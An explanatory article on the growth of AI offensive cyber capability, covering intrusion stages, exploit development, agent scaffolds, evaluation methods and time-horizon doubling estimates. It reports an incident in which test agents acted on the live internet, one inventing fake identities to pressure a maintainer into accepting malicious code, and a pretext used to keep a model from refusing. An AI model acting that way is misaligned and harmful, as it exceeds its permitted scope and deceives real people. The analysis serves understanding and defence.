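# Extrapolating AI offensive cyber capability: how fast it is growing and what more capable successors could do

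## What is offensive cyber capability, and how do AI systems come by it?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems without their owners' permission and act inside them, for example by copying files or shutting the system down. Criminal gangs and intelligence services have this ability. Penetration testers use the same skills with permission, as companies pay them to break in and then explain how they did it. Most findings about AI and hacking are therefore also findings about AI and defence.

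General-purpose AI models picked up these skills recently and fast. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which tests leading models, some of them before release. AISI has followed their hacking ability since 2023. In early 2024, as it recalls in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), the best of them could barely complete beginners' exercises. Most of the evidence since then concerns a handful of models:

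- Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe its hacking skills in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.
- GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, which was already on general release when AISI judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, as Willison (2026) pointed out that April.
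- GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the first model to which OpenAI gives the rating "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top of its own risk scale, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).
- GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, which AISI tested alongside GPT-6 Astra for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).
- GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it and alter it. AISI compared it with the closed models in July 2026.

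### The stages of an intrusion

Harrow Freight is an invented haulage firm with two hundred employees, a booking website and a server that runs its lorry schedules. An attacker wants to steal the firm's customer contracts and then lock it out of the schedules until it pays a ransom.

The attacker starts by finding out, from outside, what there is to attack: which of Harrow's machines face the internet, what software they run, and who works in the accounts office. The attacker might then get in through a flaw in the booking website or with a clerk's stolen password; much real hacking involves no clever code. One clerk's account on one machine is of little use, so the attacker next tries to gain privileges, meaning the rights of an administrator, who can install programs and read everybody's files. With those rights, the attacker gathers more passwords, looks round the network, and moves from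 the clerk's machine to a file server and then to the scheduling system. Finally, the attacker achieves the goal by copying the contracts out and scrambling the schedules.

Security people mostly describe attacks in the vocabulary of ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It has fourteen headings, among them reconnaissance, initial access, privilege escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration and impact. Each heading is a goal, as IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* explains, and under it MITRE lists the techniques that serve that goal. Some goals last for the whole attack, such as keeping a foothold if the computer restarts and staying unnoticed. Of the 250 entries, 30 fall under the three headings up to and including initial access, while 47 concern avoiding detection alone. The count is crude, because some techniques appear under several headings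 and a long list does not necessarily mean a hard job, but it gives a fair idea of how much remains to do once an attacker is inside.

Reliability also matters more when an attack has many steps. If each step of a ten-step attack succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 99% raises that of the whole attack to about 90%. Attackers can retry failed steps, so the real effect is smaller, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn a model that always gets stuck somewhere into one that finishes.

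### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do something the owner did not intend. Harrow's website might show a customer other customers' orders because a programmer forgot a check. When AISI's engineers used AI models to test their own research platform in 2026, one model found a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Exploiting it took five separate steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

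An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work because modern systems have several layers of defence. As Carlini and colleagues explain, a single vulnerability often permits only one forbidden action, such as reading protected memory, which is of little use with these defences in place. Exploit writers therefore often have to chain two, three or four vulnerabilities together.

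A patch is the maker's correction of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so called because the maker has had zero days to deal with it. Once the patch comes out, specialists call the flaw an N-day, and it stays dangerous to firms like Harrow until they install the patch. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days and consider them in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, since the patch shows an attacker where the flaw was. Until Harrow installs the patch, it is protected only by the time it takes somebody to work backwards from the patch to an exploit. If a model can do overnight what takes an expert three weeks, Harrow has one night to install the patch instead of three weeks.

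### Finding a flaw and building the exploit

It is a mistake to treat finding software flaws and exploiting them as one skill in AI models, though people often call both "hacking". *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes discovery, which means searching code for lines that could go wrong, from exploit development, which means finding the exact inputs that make a known flaw do something useful to an attacker.

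Models became good at finding vulnerabilities first. In March 2026 Anthropic still described Claude Opus 4.6, the model it offered before Mythos Preview, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Anthropic and Epoch AI agree that Mythos Preview then brought a large jump in exploit development. It is less clear whether discovery improved as much. Companies with early access reported finding large numbers of flaws, but they also had up to $100 million in credits for the search, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

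There is reason to expect AI systems' ability to find software flaws to differ from their ability to exploit them. The search for flaws is easy to divide up, since a thousand copies of a model can each read a different file, only one needs to succeed, and a wrong guess wastes only the time it takes to check. An exploit is more like a proof, in which each step depends on the one before. But the two skills also help each other. A working exploit confirms that a suspected flaw is real, so people have fewer false alarms to sift through. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that they might have dismissed as unexploitable after reading the source code. Mythos Preview's attempt to exploit it showed that the expected protection was missing.

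Neither skill covers running an operation from start to finish. Irregular, a company that tests models together with their developers, adds a third measure, which it calls orchestration, to vulnerability and exploitation in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. At Harrow, this would roughly mean deciding which steps to take after the clerk's machine, and in what order.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model by itself only takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot act on Harrow's network. A scaffold, the software around the model, turns it into an agent by giving it tools, some memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The tools can be ordinary, such as a command line or a debugger.

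The scaffold can be simple. For its searches, Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, looked for a possible flaw, ran the program to test it, and repeated the process until it either wrote a report or gave up. Another copy of the model then checked whether the reported flaw was real and significant. With a scaffold this simple, most of the skill came from the model. AISI also uses a simple scaffold for its narrow tests, and warns in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the results understate what the same models could do with a better one.

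An agent also needs enough tokens to finish its task. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write, and every command, page of output and line of reasoning uses some. The token budget caps the total for one task. An agent can use it to carry out steps or to plan and check them, in one long attempt or several short ones. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI estimates very roughly that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, so an agent that fails one of them may only have run out of tokens.

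Until late 2025, according to AISI, many models stalled early whatever their budget, because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. Recent models keep making progress for much longer, so a larger budget now gets them further. As AISI stresses in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an attacker needs money but no technical sophistication to raise the budget.

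### Why the skill comes with general ability

In Anthropic's own account, Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for offensive cyber skills, and that these emerged from general improvements "in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed much the same abilities weeks later, and that AISI took this as a sign of a wider trend in which offensive skill arrives as a by-product of general improvements. OpenAI's first warning about Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), reported advances in coding and cybersecurity together.

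Hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary software work. Finding a flaw means working out what a piece of code really does and comparing that with what its author meant it to do, as programmers do when they debug. Writing an exploit is programming under awkward constraints, and moving through Harrow's network takes much the same knowledge as administering it. Hacking also gives quick, clear feedback, because the program crashes or it doesn't and the password works or it doesn't. AISI finds that extra computing effort seems to help most where agents can check their own work in this way. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and says they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Both habits are as useful in hacking as in software engineering.

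Offensive cyber capability may not be purely a by-product of training AI systems to program. Developers do not publish their training data in full, and the many programming problems in it probably include plenty of security work, whether or not anyone labels it so. Either way, a company that trains a model to program better should expect it to get better at both attacking systems and repairing flaws, and must then decide who may use it and for what.

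### How testers measure it

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the model attacks a small target and proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. Each puzzle tests one skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code.

An exploit benchmark tests whether a model can write working exploits for real vulnerabilities, usually old ones that have been patched. Depending on the benchmark, success can mean anything from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice.

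A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines on which the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range The Last Ones, for instance, imitates a company network, and the attack takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full takeover.

What a score means depends on how the test is set up. Epoch AI's survey of these tests shows that ExploitBench leaves a browser engine's standard protections on, while ExploitGym turns them off. OpenAI runs a third test, CVE-Bench, without telling the model what the flaw is. The number of attempts also matters. A "pass@1" score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, whereas OpenAI reports results on its own cyber ranges as "pass@16", which counts a success if any of sixteen attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model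 that succeeds at a task one time in ten has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts. An attacker may well care more about the pass@16 figure, since one success is enough, though on a real network fifteen noisy failures might alert the defenders.

Ranges are the tests closest to a real intrusion, but they still leave out some of its difficulties. On AISI's early ranges, the attacker starts with access, no defender is watching, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The builders also planted a path for the model to find. Newer ranges add some of the missing difficulties. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark, includes attacks on real web vulnerabilities and defences on the machines themselves. AISI designed the network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) with stronger security controls and without deliberately planting a way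 through.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Someone who asks a public model to break into Harrow Freight should expect a refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of protection: training the model to refuse, classifiers that check for misuse while the model is working, and later detection of abuse that the other layers missed. OpenAI also places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. Testing a model with all these protections on would mostly measure the protections, so developers disable some of them, usually the classifiers, for trusted testers such as AISI to find out what the model itself can do.

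The result shows what the model can do for someone who defeats its safeguards, steals it or works inside the company that made it, not what an ordinary subscriber or a criminal with a subscription can get from it. It also indicates what an open-weight model of equal skill would offer everyone, because users who run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 on their own hardware can leave out the filters and retrain it to refuse less.

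Such tests are themselves risky. In July 2026, AISI gave agents a cyber range to solve with the classifiers turned off and internet access open. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

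## Are today's AI systems the least capable attackers there will ever be?

The tests described so far all measure existing models, and people who work with those models often add that the next ones will do better. The idea began as advice to office workers. Ethan Mollick is a Wharton School professor who writes about using AI at work, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2024) lists his fourth rule for doing so as "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use." Mollick makes the same claim in his book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage copied by Lynch Insights, and says that many people find it hard to grasp.

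The rule that today's AI systems are the least capable there will ever be is sensible as advice. Big Think concludes from it that a task the AI failed at is worth trying again, and also reports Mollick's estimate that AI's capability doubles every five to nine months. The rule and the estimate often appear together, but the rule would hold just as well if a doubling took fifty years.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic and first-named author of its report on Mythos Preview, was already making the same point to security people in 2023. In slides from that year, when he worked at Google DeepMind, he listed some questions to put to a language model, including an integral, then wrote "They're only going to get better" before turning to security (Carlini, 2023). He was not an enthusiast, and the blogger rob137 quotes him admitting in March 2025 that he had for years considered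 the models "fun toys" of no practical use, and that he had been wrong.

By early 2026, Nicholas Carlini had shown an audience at the Unprompted security conference a model finding unknown flaws in the Linux kernel and in Ghost, a popular publishing system. According to harryf's summary of the talk, *Nicholas Carlini* (2026), he said that models released six to twelve months earlier had almost never found such flaws. In an interview for Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), he said he aimed to work out what the models can find now and then roughly extrapolate six or twelve months ahead. He saw no end to the improvement within that period, which is a much weaker claim than that today's systems are the least capable attackers there will ever be.

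Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview went further. In an unpublished draft quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the company wrote that the model "presages an upcoming wave of models" whose attacks would far outpace defenders. At the launch in April, it wrote that it saw no reason to expect capabilities to plateau at that level. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected organisations access to the model, adds that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. Within a week, the security writer Daniel Miessler had applied the slogan to hacking, writing in *AI Only Has to Beat 3/10* (2026) that "this is the worst version it'll ever be".

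### The argument, step by step

Nobody in this group sets the argument out formally, but it seems to go like this:

1. Some AI system that exists today can find flaws, build exploits and attack networks to a certain standard.
2. Its owner can store and copy its weights, the numbers that training produces, and the people who trained it still know how they did it.
3. So the best capability in existence will not fall below today's.
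4. Developers will keep improving their models' general ability, and hacking skill will rise with it.
5. So the best capability in existence will keep rising.
6. Sooner or later, attackers get the use of whatever exists.
7. So the capability that attackers can use will keep rising.

People who repeat the slogan usually have evidence for step 3 but worry about step 7, and the two are far apart. Let M(t) be the skill of the best model in existence at time t. If no model ever disappears, each release only adds to the collection, so M(t) cannot fall, even if every new model is worse than the last.

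Let U(t) be the skill of the best model that a particular attacker can use at time t. U can fall while M stays the same, because a company can withdraw a model or tighten its filters.

### Could the best capability fall?

If Anthropic had deleted Mythos Preview in April 2026, the maximum offensive capability of AI systems would have dropped for only a few weeks. On the day Anthropic announced the model, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar one, and the comparable GPT-5.5 was on general release by the end of the month.

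Offensive cyber skill doesn't seem to depend on a secret training method that a company might lose. Mythos Preview picked it up without explicit training. Anthropic writes that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, also had no specific training for cyber tasks, yet outperformed its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on them. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld this training on purpose. A company that lost its model weights but kept its staff, data and chips could probably recover most of the skill by training another good general model.

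Lowering the capability of the strongest AI attackers for long would require destroying every copy of the strongest models at several companies, including any stolen or secret copies, and then stopping everyone from training replacements. A war that knocked out most large data centres might have a similar effect, since models can't run without chips. Neither is impossible, but a lasting drop would take an event on that scale. A pause in training would only keep the maximum capability from rising.

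Today's models may also be more capable than anyone has measured. Carlini told the podcast about a science benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 had scored roughly 40%. When he replaced the benchmark makers' scaffold with an ordinary coding scaffold, the model scored about 92%. This is one anecdote, told from memory, and the tasks did not involve hacking. Still, if a change of scaffold can more than double a score, an existing model can become a better attacker without new training. There is no obvious comparable way for a stored model to get worse, except that its knowledge of current software slowly goes out of date.

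### Will it keep rising?

The claim that AI attackers will never be less capable than they are today would be true if their capability stayed flat, and also if it tripled every month. Estimating a rate, a date or a ceiling therefore requires a measured trend. The Decoder reports that AISI put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months the following February, and that two newer models then beat even the faster trend. Both estimates fit the claim, but over two years the first multiplies a quantity by 8 and the second by about 34.

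The best reason to expect a rise is the link with general ability. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models better at programming, and so far the hacking skill has come along whether or not they wanted it. But the rise has been jerky. In one test on old Firefox flaws, Carlini and colleagues got two working exploits from Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts and 181 from Mythos Preview. Two months later, Anthropic found its next top model, Mythos 5, only modestly better than Mythos Preview at such tasks. Then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range that AISI had built, as Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December. Somebody extrapolating from the latest release alone would have forecast an explosion in April and a stall in June. (The stall may have been partly an illusion, since Mythos Preview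 had already come close to the top of many of Anthropic's own tests.)

Even Carlini, one of the people most closely associated with the argument, believed that something fundamental would eventually stop exponential growth, though he had "no earthly idea" what. In the same March 2025 essay, which Willison excerpts, he wrote that he would not be surprised if models outdid human experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years. He would be equally unsurprised if they improved only in "normal" ways.

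His colleagues make a similar argument about smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had models attack copies of real contracts in simulation and added up the money they could have stolen. That total had been doubling about every month or faster. The team had earlier predicted that this growth would eventually plateau, but in May 2026 it found no sign of that.

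The IAPS policy paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that a plateau is unlikely and recommends that governments treat the trajectory, as well as Mythos itself, as a security risk. Its evidence includes jumps in capability with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview two months later. These two jumps alone are weak evidence, since both models come from one company. A trend across many models from several companies would be much stronger.

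### What attackers can actually use

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Anthropic described it as "the same underlying model" with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable 5's filters kept its customers from using some of the capabilities the two shared.

Companies can limit use by choosing their customers. Mythos Preview went first to Anthropic's launch partners and just over forty other organisations. But such lists tend to grow, and by October 2026 Anthropic was inviting security professionals to apply for three tiers of access, which included its newer Mythos 5.1. Price can also limit use. Once their free credits ran out, participants in Glasswing were to pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times what Anthropic charged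 the public for Claude Opus 4.7.

Safeguards are a weaker barrier than restricting a model to selected customers, but they cover far more people. SecurityWeek reports that the safeguards in Opus 5 block penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning for flaws in programs without their source code. According to harryf's summary, Carlini warns that weak safeguards stop only well-meaning users, because criminals find ways round them, while very strict ones also hamper defenders. His own experience in early 2026 supports the point about weak safeguards. He said on the podcast that a harmless-sounding pretext helped keep the public version of Opus 4.6 from refusing his requests to hunt for flaws. Anthropic has since added separate filters, and according to Willison, the company said by June that nobody had found a universal way past Mythos's protections.

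A narrower bypass was enough to get the models switched off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company disabled the models for everyone that night. The government lifted the order on 30 June, eighteen days later (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored access worldwide.

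Mollick's rule is about the AI that people use, and for those eighteen days it was false for Fable 5's customers, who had to use worse AI than they had the week before. The best existing capability presumably didn't change, since Anthropic still had the weights. How much attackers lost is harder to say, because GPT-5.5 had been on general release since the spring.

A developer can also try to make its next model worse at hacking. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 shortly after announcing Mythos Preview, and wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It did not publish how well this worked. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, although its general capabilities had advanced. That is consistent with partial success, but without a version of Opus 4.7 trained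 in the ordinary way, nobody outside the company can tell whether the intervention made the difference.

Opus 5 is a similar case. In Anthropic's tests, it found vulnerabilities almost as often as Mythos 5 (79.4% of the time, compared with 80%), but it built working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says it created this gap deliberately by not training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. That may be true, but Opus 5 is also the company's cheaper model and might well have been worse at building exploits anyway.

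None of these measures works on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because the developer can't delete the copies on other people's computers or keep filters running on them. Let O(t) be the skill of the best open-weight model published by time t. An attacker with the hardware to run that model always has U(t) ≥ O(t), and O, like M, cannot fall. Withdrawals, filters and weaker successors therefore can't push that attacker's usable capability below O.

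So step 7 is false as stated, since usable capability can fall and has fallen. But attackers can still always use the best open model published so far, so their minimum capability never falls, and it rises whenever somebody publishes a better one. Anthropic's researchers expect it to rise fairly quickly. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. According to harryf's summary, Carlini predicted that within about a year a model on a laptop would match the best models of early 2026. These are forecasts, but the direction is not much in doubt. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that cheaper models had improved sharply by August.

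### Stronger attackers, harder targets

Every step of this argument is open to the objection that a break-in's success depends on the target as much as on the attacker. If a much better model comes out in the same year that Harrow Freight replaces its booking website and locks down its accounts, attackers may get less out of Harrow than before, despite having better tools. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview, which did well in AISI's simulations, could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own. Newer models have since beaten a tougher range, but their success still depends on the target.

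Defenders can also use the models. Carlini and colleagues compare them to fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of random input until it crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that they would help attackers. They did, but fuzzers are now also a standard defense for large projects. Anthropic's researchers expect defenders to come out ahead with AI too, after a difficult transition.

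When podcast hosts asked Carlini whether software makers might run out of flaws to fix, he said he didn't know. But he said that even if they fixed everything Opus 4.6 could find, the next model would probably find more, because each improvement lets models detect new kinds of flaws. Defenders would have to search again with every new model to find flaws before attackers do.

Hardening new software won't protect the many machines that go without updates. Carlini said most real break-ins happen because somebody forgot to install a patch or set something up wrongly, and he worried about models hunting for servers that nobody has updated in ten years. Sanabria (2026) similarly observed in September, in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, that flaws that are years old still give opportunistic attackers plenty to exploit, and that he had seen no rise in the use of zero-days.

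Miessler rates the typical company's defences at three out of ten and AI at five and rising. The numbers are invented, as he more or less admits, but his point about scale is a good one. A skilled human attacker has time for only a few companies, whereas software of middling skill can try millions. Harrow may have been easy to break into for years and escaped only because no competent attacker bothered to try.

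Old machines are only partly a reason for alarm, and sceptics can point out, as Epoch AI notes, that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. If attackers already profit from old flaws, a more skilful model may add little to what they gain until the easy targets run out. For neglected systems, then, the cost of an attack probably matters more than the peak skill of the best model. Peak skill matters most for well-maintained systems such as browsers, cloud platforms and banks, where only the hard flaws remain.

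### Planning for the next model

If Harrow tests its network with the best model it can get today and the attack fails, the result is evidence about the attacks it faces this year, but the scheduling server it is about to buy may be in use for ten years. It is sensible to assume that somebody will eventually attack that server with a better model than the one in the test, although Harrow can't tell from this argument when that will happen.

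Whether AI attackers will keep improving affects which defences are worth paying for. Carlini described a scaffold he began building in late 2024, which let the model edit only six files and run only three commands because it broke the machine when given more freedom. When he ran it again in 2026 with newer models, the restrictions only hindered them. A defence that relies on a model's current weaknesses, such as losing track of what it is doing in a long attack, could become useless just as quickly. Repairing the flaw, or cutting the connection between the clerk's computer and the scheduling server, helps against any attacker who would have used that route.

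The answer also affects when defenders should start. Anthropic wrote in April that securing the world's software might take years, while the models were likely to advance substantially within months. In harryf's account, Carlini asks security people to treat the problem as cryptographers treat quantum computers. Cryptographers are already replacing codes that no existing machine can break, because the replacement will take a long time and a machine that can break them may be built before they finish. They still have to decide how much to spend and which systems to do first, which requires estimating how fast quantum computers are improving.

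## How fast is the length of hacking tasks that AI can do growing?

Researchers usually measure the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, then test how long a task each new AI model can do. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced this method for software work in 2025 with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and others soon applied it to hacking. They estimate that the length of hacking tasks the best models can do has doubled roughly every five or six months since 2024. Two models from the spring of 2026 exceeded that trend.

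### From human hours to a doubling time

The method has five steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths and time human experts on them. METR pays several professionals to attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate.
2. Run each AI model on the same tasks, several times if money allows, and record whether it succeeds.
3. For each model, fit an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length.
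4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the (shorter) length at which the curve crosses 80%.
5. Plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fit a straight line.

The curve in step 3 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where P is the chance of success, t the task length, h the model's 50% horizon and a the steepness of the curve. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. (METR uses natural logarithms, which changes the value of a but not the curve.)

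Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours and a slope of a = 0.6. A job that would take Harrow Freight's penetration tester 12.8 hours is two doublings longer than that horizon, so the model's chance of doing it is 1/(1 + exp(0.6 × 2)), or about 23%. At the 80% horizon, P is 0.8, so a(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. This makes t roughly a fifth of h, so raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the model's horizon from 3.2 hours to about 39 minutes.

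If all models have the same slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same pace. The line in step 5 is log₂ h = c + T/D, where T is the release date in months, D is the doubling time in months and c is a constant. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D), which is about 2.3 for a doubling time of ten months and 5.3 for five months.

A three-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among three-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5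 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

That matters to an attacker who plans to keep trying. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a model either passed all its attempts at a task or failed them all, compared with about 60% if attempts had been independent. The earlier formula for repeated attempts assumes independence, so it overstates how much retries help. For GPT-5 on these two-hour tasks, it predicts near-certain success within sixteen attempts, but the real ceiling may be closer to two thirds.

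### Six minutes in 2025, three hours in 2026

Sean Peters, a software engineer, made an early estimate for hacking as a self-funded hobby project. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five datasets. Two of the datasets consist of short terminal commands that take an expert seconds or minutes. The other three consist of capture-the-flag tasks, from puzzles for school pupils to problems from international contests. The first team to solve the hardest task took 25 hours. Peters ran nine models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fitted the trend to the seven he considered state of the art. The horizon doubled about every five months, and the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

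Peters acknowledged several weaknesses. He had estimated most of the human times, often with an AI model's help. Each model got one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls, even on the hardest puzzles. OpenAI's small o4-mini model did slightly better than its larger o3, which he attributed to noise.

Peters told his funders in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that his project led to Lyptus Research, a not-for-profit group in Australia. The group published *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons* in 2026. All the longer tasks in the first study had been competition puzzles, so the new report added two benchmarks of real vulnerabilities to the original five datasets. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 452* that Lyptus assembled 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive-security professionals. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months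 since 2019, but every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, reached 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

Most of the difference between Peters's six minutes and Lyptus's three hours must come from how the two studies timed people and tested models, so it would be a mistake to estimate a growth rate from the two results. The models are about eight months apart, and the horizon would have had to double every seven weeks to account for the whole difference. At Lyptus's own recent rate, the horizon eight months before it reached 3.2 hours would have been a little over an hour.

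Their long-run rates disagree too. Both studies start with GPT-2 in 2019, but Peters finds a doubling time of five months and Lyptus finds 9.8 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives Lyptus's horizon for GPT-2 as 30 seconds. Extending Peters's trend back from six minutes puts GPT-2 at well under a second, shorter than almost anything in his datasets. A doubling time fitted over seven years therefore depends heavily on how GPT-2 is scored on trivial tasks. Peters gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 zero on every capture-the-flag task without running them, which was probably fair. The figures for models since 2024 are much more useful for estimating the current speed of progress.

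### AISI's revised estimates

AISI calculates horizons from its own suite of narrow hacking tasks and reports them at 80% reliability, so its numbers look small beside Lyptus's. For example, it gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. With the slope assumed above, that would correspond to about 80 minutes at 50% reliability.

The eight-month doubling time that AISI estimated in November 2025 applied to both levels of reliability. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months is for the 80% horizon, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The calculation included so few models that a single unusual one might have produced the result, so AISI repeated it leaving out each model in turn. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat this trend.

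A shorter estimate can mean that progress has sped up, or that the researchers fitted the line to different models. The Lyptus data give either 9.8 or 5.7 months depending only on where the line starts. AISI describes its revision as an acceleration, and there is decent evidence for that, because two models from different companies beat even the faster trend. But AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether those models marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

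The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, saw less of a jump. Its *The AI security landscape* compares Mythos Preview's 93% on one benchmark with scores of around 80% for the leading models at the start of 2026, and judges the result only slightly above what one would have projected. But near the top of a scale, a small rise in percentage can reflect a large gain in capability. Going from 80% to 93% cuts failures from 20 in a hundred to 7. On the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, that improvement on tasks of a given length means the model's time horizon has quadrupled. The forum may still be right that the models were on trend, but a modest rise in a score is weak evidence for it.

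| Estimate | Tasks and reliability | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Hacking, 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus, long run | Hacking, 50% | 2019 to early 2026 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, recent | Hacking, 50% | 2024 to early 2026 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking, 50% and 80% | Up to late 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
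| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking, 80% | Late 2024 to early 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's first estimate | Software, 50% | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR's data, AISI's calculation | Software, 80% | Since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

### Comparison with software work

METR's original paper reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for o3. It also mentioned a possible acceleration in 2024, though *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that only six data points supported this at the time. METR confirmed the acceleration in January 2026 with a larger test suite, which gave a doubling time of about 4.3 months for models released after 2023. From METR's data, AISI calculated that the doubling time of the 80% horizon was 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included.

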